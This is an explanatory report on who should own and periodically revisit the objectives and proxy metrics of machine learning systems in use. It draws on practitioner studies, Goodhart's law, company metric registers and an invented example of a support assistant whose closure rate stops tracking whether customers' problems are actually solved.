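# Who is responsible for revisiting the objectives and metrics of machine learning systems in use

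## What it means to revisit an objective, and what there is to own

Machine learning systems rank posts, price loans, pick patients for extra care and answer customers' questions. Engineers build them by fitting a model to past data, rather than writing rules by hand, so that it scores well on a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation wants. The match is rarely exact, and it can get worse after launch, either because the organisation's goals change or because the quantity becomes a poorer measure of the result it wants. Someone then has to notice the problem, and someone needs the authority to change the system. Product managers, data scientists, operations teams, independent reviewers and senior leaders could all plausibly be responsible.

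The *intent* is the outcome, for people or for the business, that an organisation wants a system to achieve. The *objective* is the quantity that engineers train, tune or select the system to increase or reduce. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, similarly defines an objective as a metric that the algorithm is meant to optimise, where a metric is any number a team cares about. Most objectives are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of outcomes that are hard, slow or expensive to measure.

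A "refresh of intent" is a deliberate check of whether the intent still holds and the proxy still tracks it, ending in a decision to keep, change or retire the objective. The term is not established, and practitioners have no agreed name for this check, though they know it is needed. Zinkevich comes closest with "objective revision", which he thinks may be due when a team keeps raising the metric it optimises but then decides not to launch the result. SE-ML's *Capture the Training Objective in a Metric that is Easy to Measure*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, explains that the need arises because the objective evolves over time.

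### From intent to decision

Google's *Framing an ML problem*, a page of its developer training, uses the example of a video app whose ideal outcome is to recommend useful videos. To act on that intent, the team needs a quantity to increase. The natural choice would be the usefulness of each recommendation, but the data don't record whether a viewer found a video useful. So the team picks a proxy, such as whether the viewer shared or liked the video, and the working objective becomes a high rate of shares and likes. The model trains on past viewings, each labeled by whether a share or like followed, and learns to predict that label for a new viewer and a new video. The product code then uses the prediction to decide what to show.

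Google acknowledges that no proxy label is perfect. Most viewers never press "like", and some people share videos because they dislike them. Clicks on the play button reward clickbait, while viewing time favours long videos over short ones. Google advises teams to choose the proxy with the fewest problems. It also advises using a separate success metric to judge whether the whole effort worked, and for the video app it suggests 20% more time on the site. But time on site is also a proxy, so a team that checks shares and likes against it still has no direct evidence about usefulness.

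The last step, from prediction to decision, can fail on its own. In another of Google's examples, an app stores a video in a cheap cache if the model predicts 30 to 50 views and does not cache it if the model predicts fewer than 30. For a video that gets 30 views, training treats predictions of 28 and 32 as equally good, but the app caches the video only if the prediction is 32.

The choice of proxy also depends heavily on what data are available. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they turn a vague aim, such as finding patients with the greatest "healthcare need", into something a model can predict. The interviewees worked from the data they had, and weighed how well a candidate measure captured the aim against its simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings and cost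 to obtain. When one candidate proved too hard to predict, they swapped in another. This is sensible under constraints, but it means a proxy can be a compromise from the start. If better records become available two years later, the reason for the compromise no longer applies, but only someone who remembers that reason will know this.

The goals that a model is meant to serve can be unclear or in conflict. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a chapter in an online textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, separates the goals of the organisation, the product, its users and the model, and shows how they can conflict. In its example, a firm licenses a legal chatbot to attorneys who want new clients. A better model answers more questions outright, which pleases visitors but sends fewer of them to the attorneys who pay for it. Zinkevich doubts that a "true" objective often exists, noting that team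 members frequently cannot agree on one and think they know it until they look at the data. Anyone checking an objective later therefore needs a record of what the organisation originally intended. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, says that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Without one, a reviewer can see that a metric has risen but cannot judge whether the model is doing what the organisation intended.

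### Drift, a failing proxy and a changed goal

Three faults can make a working system go wrong over time, and people often respond by retraining the model, whichever fault they face. Let *x* stand for the inputs, *y* for the quantity the model predicts, and *z* for the outcome the organisation wants.

*Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in the relation between the inputs and *y*. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, distinguishes three kinds: a change in the mix of inputs, P(*x*); a change in how often each answer occurs, P(*y*); and "concept drift", a change in P(*y*|*x*), where the same input now goes with a different answer. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that writers use "data drift" and "concept drift" interchangeably.

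In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans that the platform LendingClub made in 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The share of borrowers who defaulted had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual default rates, and one adjustment to the overall level removed most of the error. If the relation between borrowers' features and default had changed, the models would have needed retraining. Both repairs take *y*, here default, as given. Shoeibi and colleagues state that default is itself a proxy for credit risk and that they held its definition fixed throughout, so their audit could find no problem even if default had stopped measuring what the lender cared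 about.

A proxy is *failing* when the relation between *y* and *z* has changed, even though the model may predict *y* as well as it ever did. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation model whose accuracy on stored test data stays stable while user satisfaction deteriorates. Examining *x* and *y* will not reveal this fault, so somebody has to measure *z*, at least on a sample.

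A *changed goal* replaces *z* with another outcome. A company moves from winning customers to keeping them, a law changes, or the public stops tolerating something. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls one version "alignment drift", in which a model's behaviour stays the same while safety or cultural standards change. The system can also cause the change. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe a prosecutor's office that uses scores to prioritise cases. The scores affect which witnesses are interviewed and which evidence is analysed, so the office soon faces a different caseload from the one it built the model for. They conclude that people must keep revisiting the choice of objective. Measurement can inform that choice but cannot settle it, because the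 choice depends on what people want.

An objective is *outdated* when it no longer serves the intent, even though the model still predicts or optimises it well. This can happen because a proxy is failing or because the goal has changed. Retraining on the same objective can fix drift, but if the proxy is failing, it fits the model more closely to a bad target, and if the goal has changed, it makes the system better at something nobody wants any more.

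### An invented example: the support assistant

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' support tickets. The company wants customers to get their problems solved without a wait. It cannot see directly whether a problem is solved, so it tunes the assistant to raise the share of tickets closed without a human. A ticket closes when the customer confirms the answer or says nothing for two days.

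At launch, the assistant closes 70% of tickets by itself, and a careful check of a sample shows that 90% of those were solved. The assistant therefore solves 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%, of all tickets.

Over the next year the team releases a series of cheaper, faster versions. Before each release it runs an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The closure rate does not differ between versions, so the team releases each one. But the newer versions answer awkward questions with a link to a help page, and when customers who get nowhere with the link give up, their tickets count as closed. After a year the assistant still closes 70% of tickets, but only 60% of those are truly solved, so the share of all tickets it solves has fallen to 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. On 10,000 tickets a month, the number closed but unsolved has risen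 from 700 to 2,800.

Retraining on recent tickets would make the problem worse. The share of logged "successes" that are false has risen from one in ten at launch to four in ten now, and these would train the model to end conversations with a link to a help page.

The same company could also face the other two faults, drift and a changed goal. Drift would occur if it launched a new product that the assistant had never seen. The closure rate might drop to 55%, everyone would notice, and retraining on the new tickets would probably fix it. The goal would change if the company decided that a person should call every customer who asks about cancelling. Closure without a human would then be the wrong target for those tickets, no matter how many the assistant actually solved, but the dashboard would still show a high closure rate.

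The slide from 63% to 42% is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Selecting for a measure exploits the places where it differs from the goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. A version that copies them slightly better on wide, easy roads can earn a better average score than another version while handling rare hazards catastrophically worse. People also tend to treat a measure as if it were the goal it was meant to represent, which is called *surrogation*.

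### Five rights and duties

There are at least five separate things to "own" about the closure rate, and an organisation can give each one to a different person.

| Right or duty | What it covers | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Define the goal | State the intent, and decide when it has changed | Decide that customers should leave with their problem solved |
| Choose the proxy | Pick the number that stands for the goal and the data behind it | Count two days of silence as a closed ticket |
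| Watch the fit | Compare the proxy with the real outcome at intervals | Ask a sample of customers whether the problem went away |
| Call a review | Make a refresh of intent happen | Put the fall from 90% to 60% in front of people who must respond |
| Change or stop the system | Replace the objective, roll back a version or switch the system off | Withdraw the versions that answer with links |

A *metric owner* is the named person responsible for a metric's definition, its use and the decision to change it. The owner can delegate monitoring. An *unowned metric* is one used to steer a system when nobody has both the duty to question it and the power to change it. This can happen even when everyone does their job. Suppose the head of support set the goal and moved on to other things, and the data scientist who chose the closure rate has changed teams. Operations staff watch the dashboard for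 outages. A vice-president has the power to shut the assistant down but sees only a steady 70% closure rate, while customers still can't get their problems solved.

De Unánue and Sobrino say that the stakeholder should choose the objective and the data scientist should set out the options and the consequences of each. The Federal Reserve leaves the division of work to each bank but considers it sound practice to name the individuals responsible for key activities over a model's life. Naveed and colleagues say that effective monitoring depends on clearly assigned responsibilities and on the organisation's ability to act on what the monitoring detects. None of this settles which role should hold which right, and the roles see different parts of the chain.

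*Product managers*, or business owners where a system has no product team, decide what a product should do for its users and the business. They usually know best what the system is meant to achieve.

Data scientists and machine learning engineers choose the data, the target and the model. According to *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), data scientists tend to judge their work by accuracy on held-out test data, which measures how well the model predicts the target.

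*Operations* teams deploy the system, keep it running and monitor it, so they are often the first to see a number move.

*Independent reviewers* examine models they did not build. Part of their work is *validation*, which checks that a model performs as expected and suits its intended use. The intended use matters because, as the Federal Reserve warns, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The regulators also want *effective challenge*, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to bring about change. Some organisations give the task to a *model review board*, a permanent group that approves, sets conditions on or stops the release or continued use of models.

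*Senior leadership* sets the whole organisation's goals, which for a corporation are usually revenue and profit, according to Columbia University's *Ethical Principles, OKRs, and KPIs*. Leaders rarely see an individual proxy, but they control budgets and can overrule every other role on the list.

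## Who sets and revisits objectives in ML teams today

Researchers have often asked practitioners how a machine learning project gets its objective, but much less often what happens to the objective afterwards. Most of the fieldwork took place between 2017 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and later studies are narrower in scope. The older findings describe how teams worked a few years ago and are most reliable where newer work agrees with them.

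### Agreeing on a metric before launch

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues spent the 2021–22 academic year interviewing 18 engineers who looked after models in use, in fields from advertising to self-driving cars. Eight stressed judging a model by product metrics, such as how many users click or cancel, and not by accuracy alone. An engineer at a marketing and analytics firm said the first task on every new project was to find out which metric the customers cared about. At a company that makes a website builder, the product team checked every model change, and a change went to all users only if it produced a statistically significant rise in subscriptions.

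These engineers chose the metric as an explicit step, together with other people. In a longer version of the same study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) add that mature teams defined a product metric before the first release, after consulting business analysts, product managers or customers. One manager in banking thought that many projects fail because nobody measures anything the organisation values, and wanted engineers to report to their bosses on the same business metrics as everyone else.

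The researchers knew the teams they call "mature" only through the engineers' accounts. They did not compare results between teams that agreed on a metric and teams that didn't, so the interviews can't show that agreeing on one leads to better systems. They also interviewed only ML engineers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A product manager might have described the same meetings differently, and it is unclear whether "consulting" the product manager meant asking for a decision or an opinion.

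### Who takes part

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that collected 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022. Respondents could tick several roles to show who in their organisation actively deals with a project's requirements, meaning what the system has to do and how well. Of the 170 who answered this question, 56% ticked project leads, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers, who specialise in this work. Product owners came up only among the roles that respondents typed in themselves, which together accounted for another 11%.

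These figures suggest that requirements are shared work, but the survey question did not ask who makes the final decision. The two roles at the top of the list were also the two largest groups of respondents, with data scientists first and project leads second. The paper's margins of error, about a quarter of a percentage point, are far too small. Even a random sample of 170 people would have a margin of about seven points either way, and Alves and colleagues recruited through partner companies and social media rather than at random, so the gap between project leads and data scientists is not meaningful.

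Respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as the most important and most complex stage of a project. Two thirds named managing customers' expectations among the hardest tasks in defining requirements, 57% named aligning requirements with the available data, and about a third named selecting metrics. In their own words, they complained of unclear goals, poor understanding of the business, and customers or subject experts who were not available.

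Many teams also keep poor records of what they decided. Almost 17% of respondents said that nobody documented the requirements. The most common format, at 37%, was the computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write code, run it and add comments. Someone who later wants to check what a model was for may have to look in a former colleague's notebook.

Who influences the objectives also depends on whether the model or the product comes first. Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, most of them outside the biggest technology companies. Thirteen organisations built a model first and then designed a product around it. Another thirteen started from a product, usually an existing one, and derived the model's requirements from it, while the remaining two developed both in parallel. In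 the model-first organisations with separate teams, the product team typically joined late and had little bargaining power, and the model's abilities shaped what the product would do. A data scientist in such a project may set the objective before anyone responsible for the product has worked out what the system is meant to achieve.

Projects that started from the product could also lack a clear objective. Model teams often did not receive product requirements in a form they could use. Data scientists would receive some data and a request to predict something accurately, then try to guess the purpose. One model team did not know which domain its model was meant for, so it could not decide which data was relevant. Requirements rarely went beyond accuracy and data security, and only two participants from model teams had received any about fairness.

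Goals often became clearer once a product team or client had seen a first model and could say what was wrong with it. This kind of revision happens during development, when everyone involved is still around and expects changes. Nahar and Lewis's participants included only five managers and no clients, and at several organisations they heard from just one person. Their account of who held the power therefore comes mostly from the technical side.

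### One goal, three definitions

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project at a subsidiary of a large US e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked at the company as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. The subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, known in the trade as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

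Quality was not something the company had on record, and the definition changed as the work went on.

| What counted as a good lead | Where the definition came from | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One that brings the dealer business | The business team, after disagreement over whether the lead's salary or the dealer's stock of cars mattered | Too vague to predict |
| One that a particular dealer will finance | The business and data science teams together | Too few dealers shared their approval records |
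| One with a credit score above 500 | Business analysts, from market research and trade wisdom | The models could not separate scores close to 500 |

CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied by supplier. The data scientist was struggling to reconcile them when the analysts mentioned that dealers were far more likely to finance someone with a score above 500. This reduced the task to sorting leads into two groups. But many leads fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes the cutoff, and the best models did little better than chance there. The team tried free tax statistics by postal area, which didn't help. It considered buying data from a credit bureau but could not test the data before paying for it. The project stopped two months later.

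No single person chose this objective. The project manager supplied the intent, the data scientists rejected a target because they lacked the records to predict it, and the analysts set the threshold. Each step was reasonable, but together they changed how the system would have treated borrowers. Matching leads to dealers would have given most applicants some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to finance them. Under the 500 rule, CarCorp might never have sent dealers an applicant with a score of 480, even if dealers had financed such people before. Matching would also have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was simply fairer. The people on the project did not explicitly discuss either effect.

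By the end, the team had also come to understand the project in terms of the substitute. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned the original question of how to send dealers better leads. This looks like surrogation, and it began before the system had any users.

This is one project at one company, although the researchers saw similar patterns in other projects there. The proxy swapping that Guerdan and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that the pattern has lasted. But CarCorp's system never launched, so the case is evidence about how people set an objective, not about who, if anyone, would have revisited the 500 rule a year later.

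### Changing an objective once work is under way

None of these studies was designed to examine who revisits an objective after launch. Their only direct evidence is one expert judgement, one engineer's account of a dropped experiment, and a brief description of a company that revised its requirements with an outside supplier.

*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017), a white paper by Barocas and three other researchers, says that teams make many decisions about how to formulate a problem early and quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and "only rarely" revisit those decisions critically. Passi and Barocas quote this passage, which fits what happened at CarCorp but gives no figure for how often teams do this.

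Shankar and colleagues interviewed an engineer who worked on recommender systems at a company with at least 1,000 employees. The engineer was testing a change that had produced a large gain on the product metric when the company changed its key product metrics, and the engineer's team abandoned the experiment. The engineer explained that these metrics rotate with the company's priorities, so revenue might matter most at one point and the number of installs or clicks at another.

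So somebody at this company had the power to change the metric, and the change stopped work that looked successful. The engineer doesn't say who decided or what evidence they had. The talk of rotating priorities suggests that the company's goal had changed and the metric followed. A full refresh of intent would also require checking whether the old metric, such as installs, was still a good sign that users were getting something they wanted. The engineer doesn't mention anyone checking this, or what happened to models that were already running. If engineers had tuned a recommender to increase installs, a new metric on the company's dashboard would not by itself change what that recommender promoted.

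Frequent changes of metric also disrupt experiments. A manager of engineers working on advertising told the researchers that trying out a new feature idea took more than three months from start to finish. A company that changed its key metric every quarter would change it during nearly every experiment of that length. In their longer paper, Shankar and colleagues treat a change of metric during a release as a problem for the engineers responsible, and suggest tools that would reduce the wasted work. That is fair from an engineer's position, but the company would also waste work by finishing an experiment on a metric it no longer believes in. The useful question is therefore when to make such changes and how much warning to give.

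Nahar and Lewis describe a company that used a model for quality control in its own production process. Four data scientists at another firm built the model, and a small in-house product team used the system. The product team worked with the data scientists to define and revise the model's requirements, and clearly held the stronger position in negotiations. Here the people who depended on the result could ask for a different target. At another organisation, building a health product for a government client, the developers heard from the client only when something went wrong. A proxy metric that failed without causing visible trouble could have stayed in place for a long time.

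### What teams check instead

Most of the remaining evidence is indirect. It concerns whether teams collect the information a review would need and what they look at while a system is running.

Only 11 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied gathered any telemetry, data recorded automatically from a product in use. Organisations often neither planned who would evaluate the model in use nor assigned anyone to do it. Naveed and colleagues, in their 2026 review of monitoring research, consider clear responsibilities essential. Where telemetry existed, it belonged to the product or operations team, and the data scientists could not always see it. Some data scientists thought that product and operations staff knew too little about data science to give useful feedback.

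There was a similar gap in responsibility for the whole product. Several data scientists said their duties ended when they delivered an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either. Each team could reasonably believe the other was checking whether the product worked.

Later surveys give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), an international survey of practitioners, found that many models in production had no monitoring. Teams that did monitor looked mainly at inputs, outputs and the decisions that followed. A support team could track all three and still not know whether customers' problems were solved. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring added to their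 workload and that they were worn out by alerts. They wanted tools that would set up monitors automatically, better support for tracking performance and fairness, and advice on fixing faults. Apart from the fairness checks, these would mostly help a team keep a model meeting its existing target.

The engineers in the earlier interviews worked regularly on evaluation, but they focused on the test data. Ten of the 18 described updating their test sets after failures in live use. At one small company, three people met every week to review wrong predictions, and analysts then collected more examples of the same kind. Such updates keep a test realistic, but they don't involve reconsidering what counts as a right answer.

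Sometimes a team changed a system's priorities by adding a rule around the model. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company told Shankar and colleagues that the company had to save resources for hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic. It had fixed rules for such critical customers, and it could hold back a model change even if the change raised the overall metric. The company's priorities had changed, and it apparently made an exception and left the metric as it was. Such exceptions are quick to make, but they accumulate. Another engineer considered it too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them.

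In one such fix, a financial technology company was slowly releasing a chatbot that suggested replies for customer support. When a suggestion looked odd, someone from the product side would message the engineers to ask whether to add a rule to block it. This is the closest these studies come to showing who judges the output of a language-model product, but it dates from 2021 or 2022 and concerns only individual bad replies. None of the studies covered who owns the evaluations of such a product, meaning the test questions and grading standards, which do much to define what counts as an improvement.

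Shome, Cruz and colleagues conducted the most recent interviews, published in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026). They spoke to 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025 about turning a prototype in a notebook into a system that runs by itself. They recruited through their own networks and social media, and only one participant was a product manager. They identified 23 changes that engineers make along the way, such as splitting code into modules, testing for missing data and setting up alerts, but none was a review of the objective. Since the questions were about engineering and software quality, this is only weak evidence that teams skip such reviews.

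Shome and colleagues attribute the 23 changes to the loss of human oversight when code moves out of a notebook. In a notebook, a person runs the code piece by piece, looks at each result and decides whether to carry on. Nobody does this in an automated system, so engineers have to build replacements for the person's judgement, a burden the paper calls "oversight debt". An automatic test can replace a glance at a table to spot missing values. It is much harder to replace a person who looks at the results and wonders whether the team is predicting the right thing, and none of the 23 changes does so. In one change that would help a later reviewer, some practitioners moved their notes on why they had chosen a model or filtered the data from the notebook to permanent documentation.

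The study also supports the older findings about poor communication. One participant recalled developers deliberately keeping their decisions from the operations team to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then introduced errors that gradually made the system's results worse without stopping it, and the participant thought the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic alerts, which can catch data errors like these. If the developers had instead changed what the model was meant to predict, the operations team would have been equally uninformed, and the alerts might never have gone off.

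All of this gets harder over time, because models can stay in use after the people who remember their purpose have left. The engineer at the website-builder company, where the product team tested every change against subscriptions, told Shankar and colleagues that some of the company's models were six or seven years old. In the earlier paper, the same engineer admitted having no great expectations of what some old, badly documented models should be doing. The company had a clear rule for approving changes to its models and a named team to apply it, but a change could pass the subscription test without anyone knowing the model's original purpose.

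## The case for the product manager or business owner

Those who favour the product manager want one person from the business side who can always say what a model is for. A business owner, such as the head of lending or customer support, could do the same job.

A series of articles from the technical publisher O'Reilly states this view at length. *Bringing an AI Product to Market* (2020) makes the product manager responsible for deciding what the product is for and who will use it, defining the metrics for its success, and managing it after release. The series is advice from practitioners and doesn't compare products with and without such a manager.

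### Why the business side

The argument begins with the claim that intent is a business judgement. Zinkevich, who writes for engineers, supplies some of the best support for it. He advises teams to train on something simple and observable, such as a click or a download, but thinks that only human judgement can connect such an objective to the company's product and business plan. He asks readers to compare two versions of a system:

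| Version | Daily active users | Revenue per day | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | $4 million | $4 |
| B | 2 million | $2 million | $1 |

When one version of a system is expected to attract more users and another to earn more money, a team running either version would probably not switch to the other. This reluctance can be reasonable because the predicted changes may not happen, and each metric covers a risk that worries the team. Better forecasts would help, but someone would still have to decide whether the company prefers more users or more money.

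Zinkevich also describes when that decision is needed. Early in a project most metrics rise together, so the choice of objective matters little. Later the gains shrink, and an experiment that raises one metric lowers another. If changes that improve the model's predictions make the product worse more and more often, he thinks it is time to revisit the objective. When the objective doesn't cover the team's concerns, he advises changing either the objective or the product goals instead of spending more time on new inputs to the model. An engineer can change the objective, but changing the product goals usually takes authority over the product.

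O'Reilly gives the example of a health and fitness company that changed its goal. The company found that the people who removed offensive posts from its platform were exhausted and in poor mental health. An AI system could in principle have taken over the work, but a good one would have needed years of research. The company instead dropped the most social parts of the platform, which limited its growth. Improving a moderation model's accuracy would not have produced that option. O'Reilly doesn't say who made the decision, but includes it among the trade-offs that AI product managers have to weigh.

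Advocates add that product managers hear from users and are accountable for results. In Google's list of roles on a machine learning team, the product manager works with end-users and other stakeholders, writes the requirements and, with the engineering manager's help, matches business problems to possible solutions. The ML engineer delivers a model that predicts well enough to meet the business goals, which implies that someone else has already set them.

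Norman and Loukides (2020) argue in *AI Product Management After Deployment* that the manager's duty continues after launch. They consider it even more important to keep checking that a product serves its users and the business than to monitor its technical performance. Designers, user researchers, lawyers and customer support share this duty with the developers, and the product manager organises the response to any problem. They warn that a team that simply waits for complaints will hear them far too late. The problem may be worse for the support assistant, since a customer who gives up on a help-page link might never complain.

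### One accountable person

Zinkevich never mentions product managers in his rules on objectives and launches. In his example, an engineer improves a model that predicts app installs, and installs rise in a live experiment. At the launch review, "someone" points out that daily active users have fallen by 5%, and "the team" decides not to launch. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* similarly describes judging a feature by a full scorecard, including *guardrail metrics*, which a change must not push beyond set limits.

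Shared responsibility works as long as someone speaks up, but advocates of a single owner worry that everyone will assume somebody else has checked. *Setting and Measuring Goals* warns that when a project's goals are unclear, some team members may focus on their own part, such as model accuracy, and lose sight of the rest.

A common remedy is a responsibility chart, or RACI chart, with a row for each activity and a column for each role. Each cell shows whether the role is responsible (does the work), accountable (owns the outcome), consulted or informed. Butler's *Ownership model*, a lesson from a course on evaluating AI products, requires exactly one accountable role in each row. In Butler's chart, the product manager is accountable for monitoring and the release decision, while the ML engineer is accountable for calibrating the "judges", language models that grade the product's answers.

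Butler's teaching example shows what the rule is meant to prevent. At launch, the team has calibrated its four judges and written down its thresholds. Six months later, nobody has recalibrated the judges, the test set lacks three new kinds of question, nobody is watching the dashboard, and the thresholds are recorded only in an old chat thread.

But a chart covers only the activities someone thought to list. Butler fills in rows for calibration, monitoring and release, and proposes a quarterly audit of judges, tests and thresholds. None of these checks whether the main metric still serves the intent. Butler also has the ML engineer alert the product manager when that metric worsens by more than 5% in a week, but the support assistant's closure rate stayed at 70% all year, so it would never have triggered the alert. A company that wants the product manager to own the objective needs to add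 a row for the refresh of intent.

In *Who should own machine learning?*, Hermann and Gilchrist, who both worked at Uber, disagree with the one-person rule for new projects. At the start, they would hold product management, data science and engineering collectively accountable, and have one person from each write a single page together on the why, the what and the how. Once a model is running, they think whoever can improve it most should own it. That would be data scientists, product managers or both if refining the business problem would help most, and data scientists or engineers if work on the data or the modelling would. At very large companies, they say, engineers should be accountable for established uses.

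Their question is broader than who may change a metric. They say that at Meta, engineers own the model behind the news feed while data scientists work on metrics and experiments, so a team can own a model without owning its target. Collective accountability is also easier to defend in the first months, when all three people are involved. The support assistant went wrong later, after the people who chose its goal and proxy had moved to other work.

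### What owning a metric involves

Naming an owner achieves little unless that person has something definite to look after. A *metric register* is a single list of the metrics a company uses to steer its products. To build one, someone first has to find every metric that people use to make decisions, such as which model to train or which release to ship. Each metric then gets a named owner and a written definition exact enough that two analysts working separately would get the same number.

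The owner next writes down the intent behind the metric and the evidence that the metric tracks it, and then lists the known failure modes, which are ways the metric could improve while the outcome got worse. O'Reilly recommends that the product manager gather the team and ask how they would abuse the metric. At a ride-hailing company that wants to cut pickup times, someone will suggest refusing passengers in distant places. The company can then add trips per user as a guardrail.

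The entry also needs a review date and rules for changing or retiring the metric. The rules should specify who must agree, how much warning other teams get, and which running models may need retuning because engineers tuned them on the old version.

### What company registers govern

Several large companies have published accounts of their own registers, each built mainly so that people would calculate a number the same way. *The Journey Towards Metric Standardization* (Yu, Wu and Wang, 2021) describes uMetric, which Uber built after its teams kept producing different versions of the same metric. Two internal tools reported 6.53 million and 6.20 million "shopping sessions" for the same city and period because one of them used out-of-date filters. uMetric holds one definition of each metric, with its author and main business uses. For the most important metrics, committees of experts decide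 what the definition should cover, which data source to use, and who must act if no source is good enough.

Uber does say why it cares about one of these metrics, the share of trip offers that drivers accept. If it rises, riders should wait less and choose Uber again, which should bring drivers more income. Someone could test those links, but the quality checks that Yu and colleagues describe test whether the data are fresh, complete and free of duplicates. If acceptance rose because the system had stopped offering drivers unpopular trips, the data would still pass every check while some riders were left waiting.

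Airbnb had a similar problem. Its chief executive could ask which city had the most bookings last week and get different answers from data science and finance (Pahwa, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021, *How Airbnb achieved metric consistency at scale*). The company built a metrics platform called Minerva, which held more than 12,000 metrics by 2021. Employees can see who owns a metric and whether it is certified, and anyone at the company can update a definition, subject to code review and automatic tests. Under a related scheme that Parks, Quoss and Ellwood describe in *Data Quality at Airbnb*, the people involved agree on a plain-language description of each metric before engineers build the data behind it. The description makes the metric easier to question, but the certification itself concerns the data and the code.

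Retiring metrics has proved difficult. Pahwa and colleagues say that Minerva removed expensive datasets that people seldom used. A year later, in *Democratizing Metrics at Airbnb*, Xie and Mao (2022) counted more than 30,000 metrics and complained of a "metric swamp", in which employees added temporary metrics and never removed them. Even a well-enforced rule for removing little-used metrics would not remove an outdated objective, because it would always keep a misleading metric that everyone watches.

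In *Using Metrics Layer to Standardize and Scale Experimentation at DoorDash*, Balasubramani (2023) admits that metrics at the food delivery company had no clear owners and that nobody had to approve changes to their definitions. Each metric now has a file with a description, a formula and an owner, and colleagues review changes for technical and business accuracy. The published example, the rate at which visits lead to orders, also has a field for the desired direction, set to "increase", but none for why an increase is desirable, how the metric might mislead or when someone should revisit it.

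Product managers are also less prominent in these accounts than the case for them would suggest. At DoorDash, data scientists create most of the metrics. At Airbnb, data engineers certify about half of the metrics used in experiments. In an example from Lyft's *Metric Semantic Layer* (2026), the owners of a data table are listed as a metric's "operational owner". This makes sense for a register of calculations, since the owner should be able to repair them. A register that also covers purpose probably needs to name two owners for each metric.

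In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that comes closer to a record of purpose. Designers would keep updating it after launch, recording the assumptions behind what a system optimises and any changes to them. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), designers list performance metrics and failure modes in one section and explain in another how the system will remain accountable to outside parties. Gilbert and colleagues filled in examples themselves, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, so their paper can't show whether a company would keep such a document up to date.

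### A register entry for the support assistant

Google's *Measuring success*, a page of its developer training, has a quiz question on how to judge a language model that answers customers, a product very similar to the support assistant. The correct answer is a fall from 72% to 50% in the share of resolved cases that need a human. That is nearly the same measure as the assistant's closure rate, and its value depends on how the company decides that a case is "resolved". Google rejects favourable feedback from early users as an answer because such feedback is usually not a number, yet asking customers would have exposed the assistant's decline. Google does advise elsewhere on the page that the right metric may change after launch, for instance if revenue from recommendations rises while subscriptions fall.

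The entry below keeps the closure rate and adds the information its owner would need to question it. The thresholds and dates are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Closure rate without a human |
| Owner | Product manager for customer support, by name, with a named deputy |
| Keeper of the calculation | A named data scientist |
| Definition | Tickets closed without a human, divided by all tickets opened that month; a ticket closes when the customer confirms the answer or says nothing for two days |
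| Used for | Tuning the assistant and approving new versions |
| Intent | Customers get their problems solved without a wait |
| Evidence for the link | At launch, 90% of a checked sample of closed tickets were solved |
| Known failure modes | Customers give up; answers consist of a link; customers return by phone and open a new case |
| Regular check | Support staff contact the customers behind 200 randomly chosen closed tickets each month |
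| Next review | In six months, or at once if fewer than 80% of the sample were solved, the owner leaves, or the company changes its policy on any type of ticket |
| Changing it | The owner decides after consulting data science and operations, gives a month's notice unless customers are being harmed, and lists every model tuned on the old version |
| Retiring it | The owner records the reason and confirms that no release decision still depends on it |

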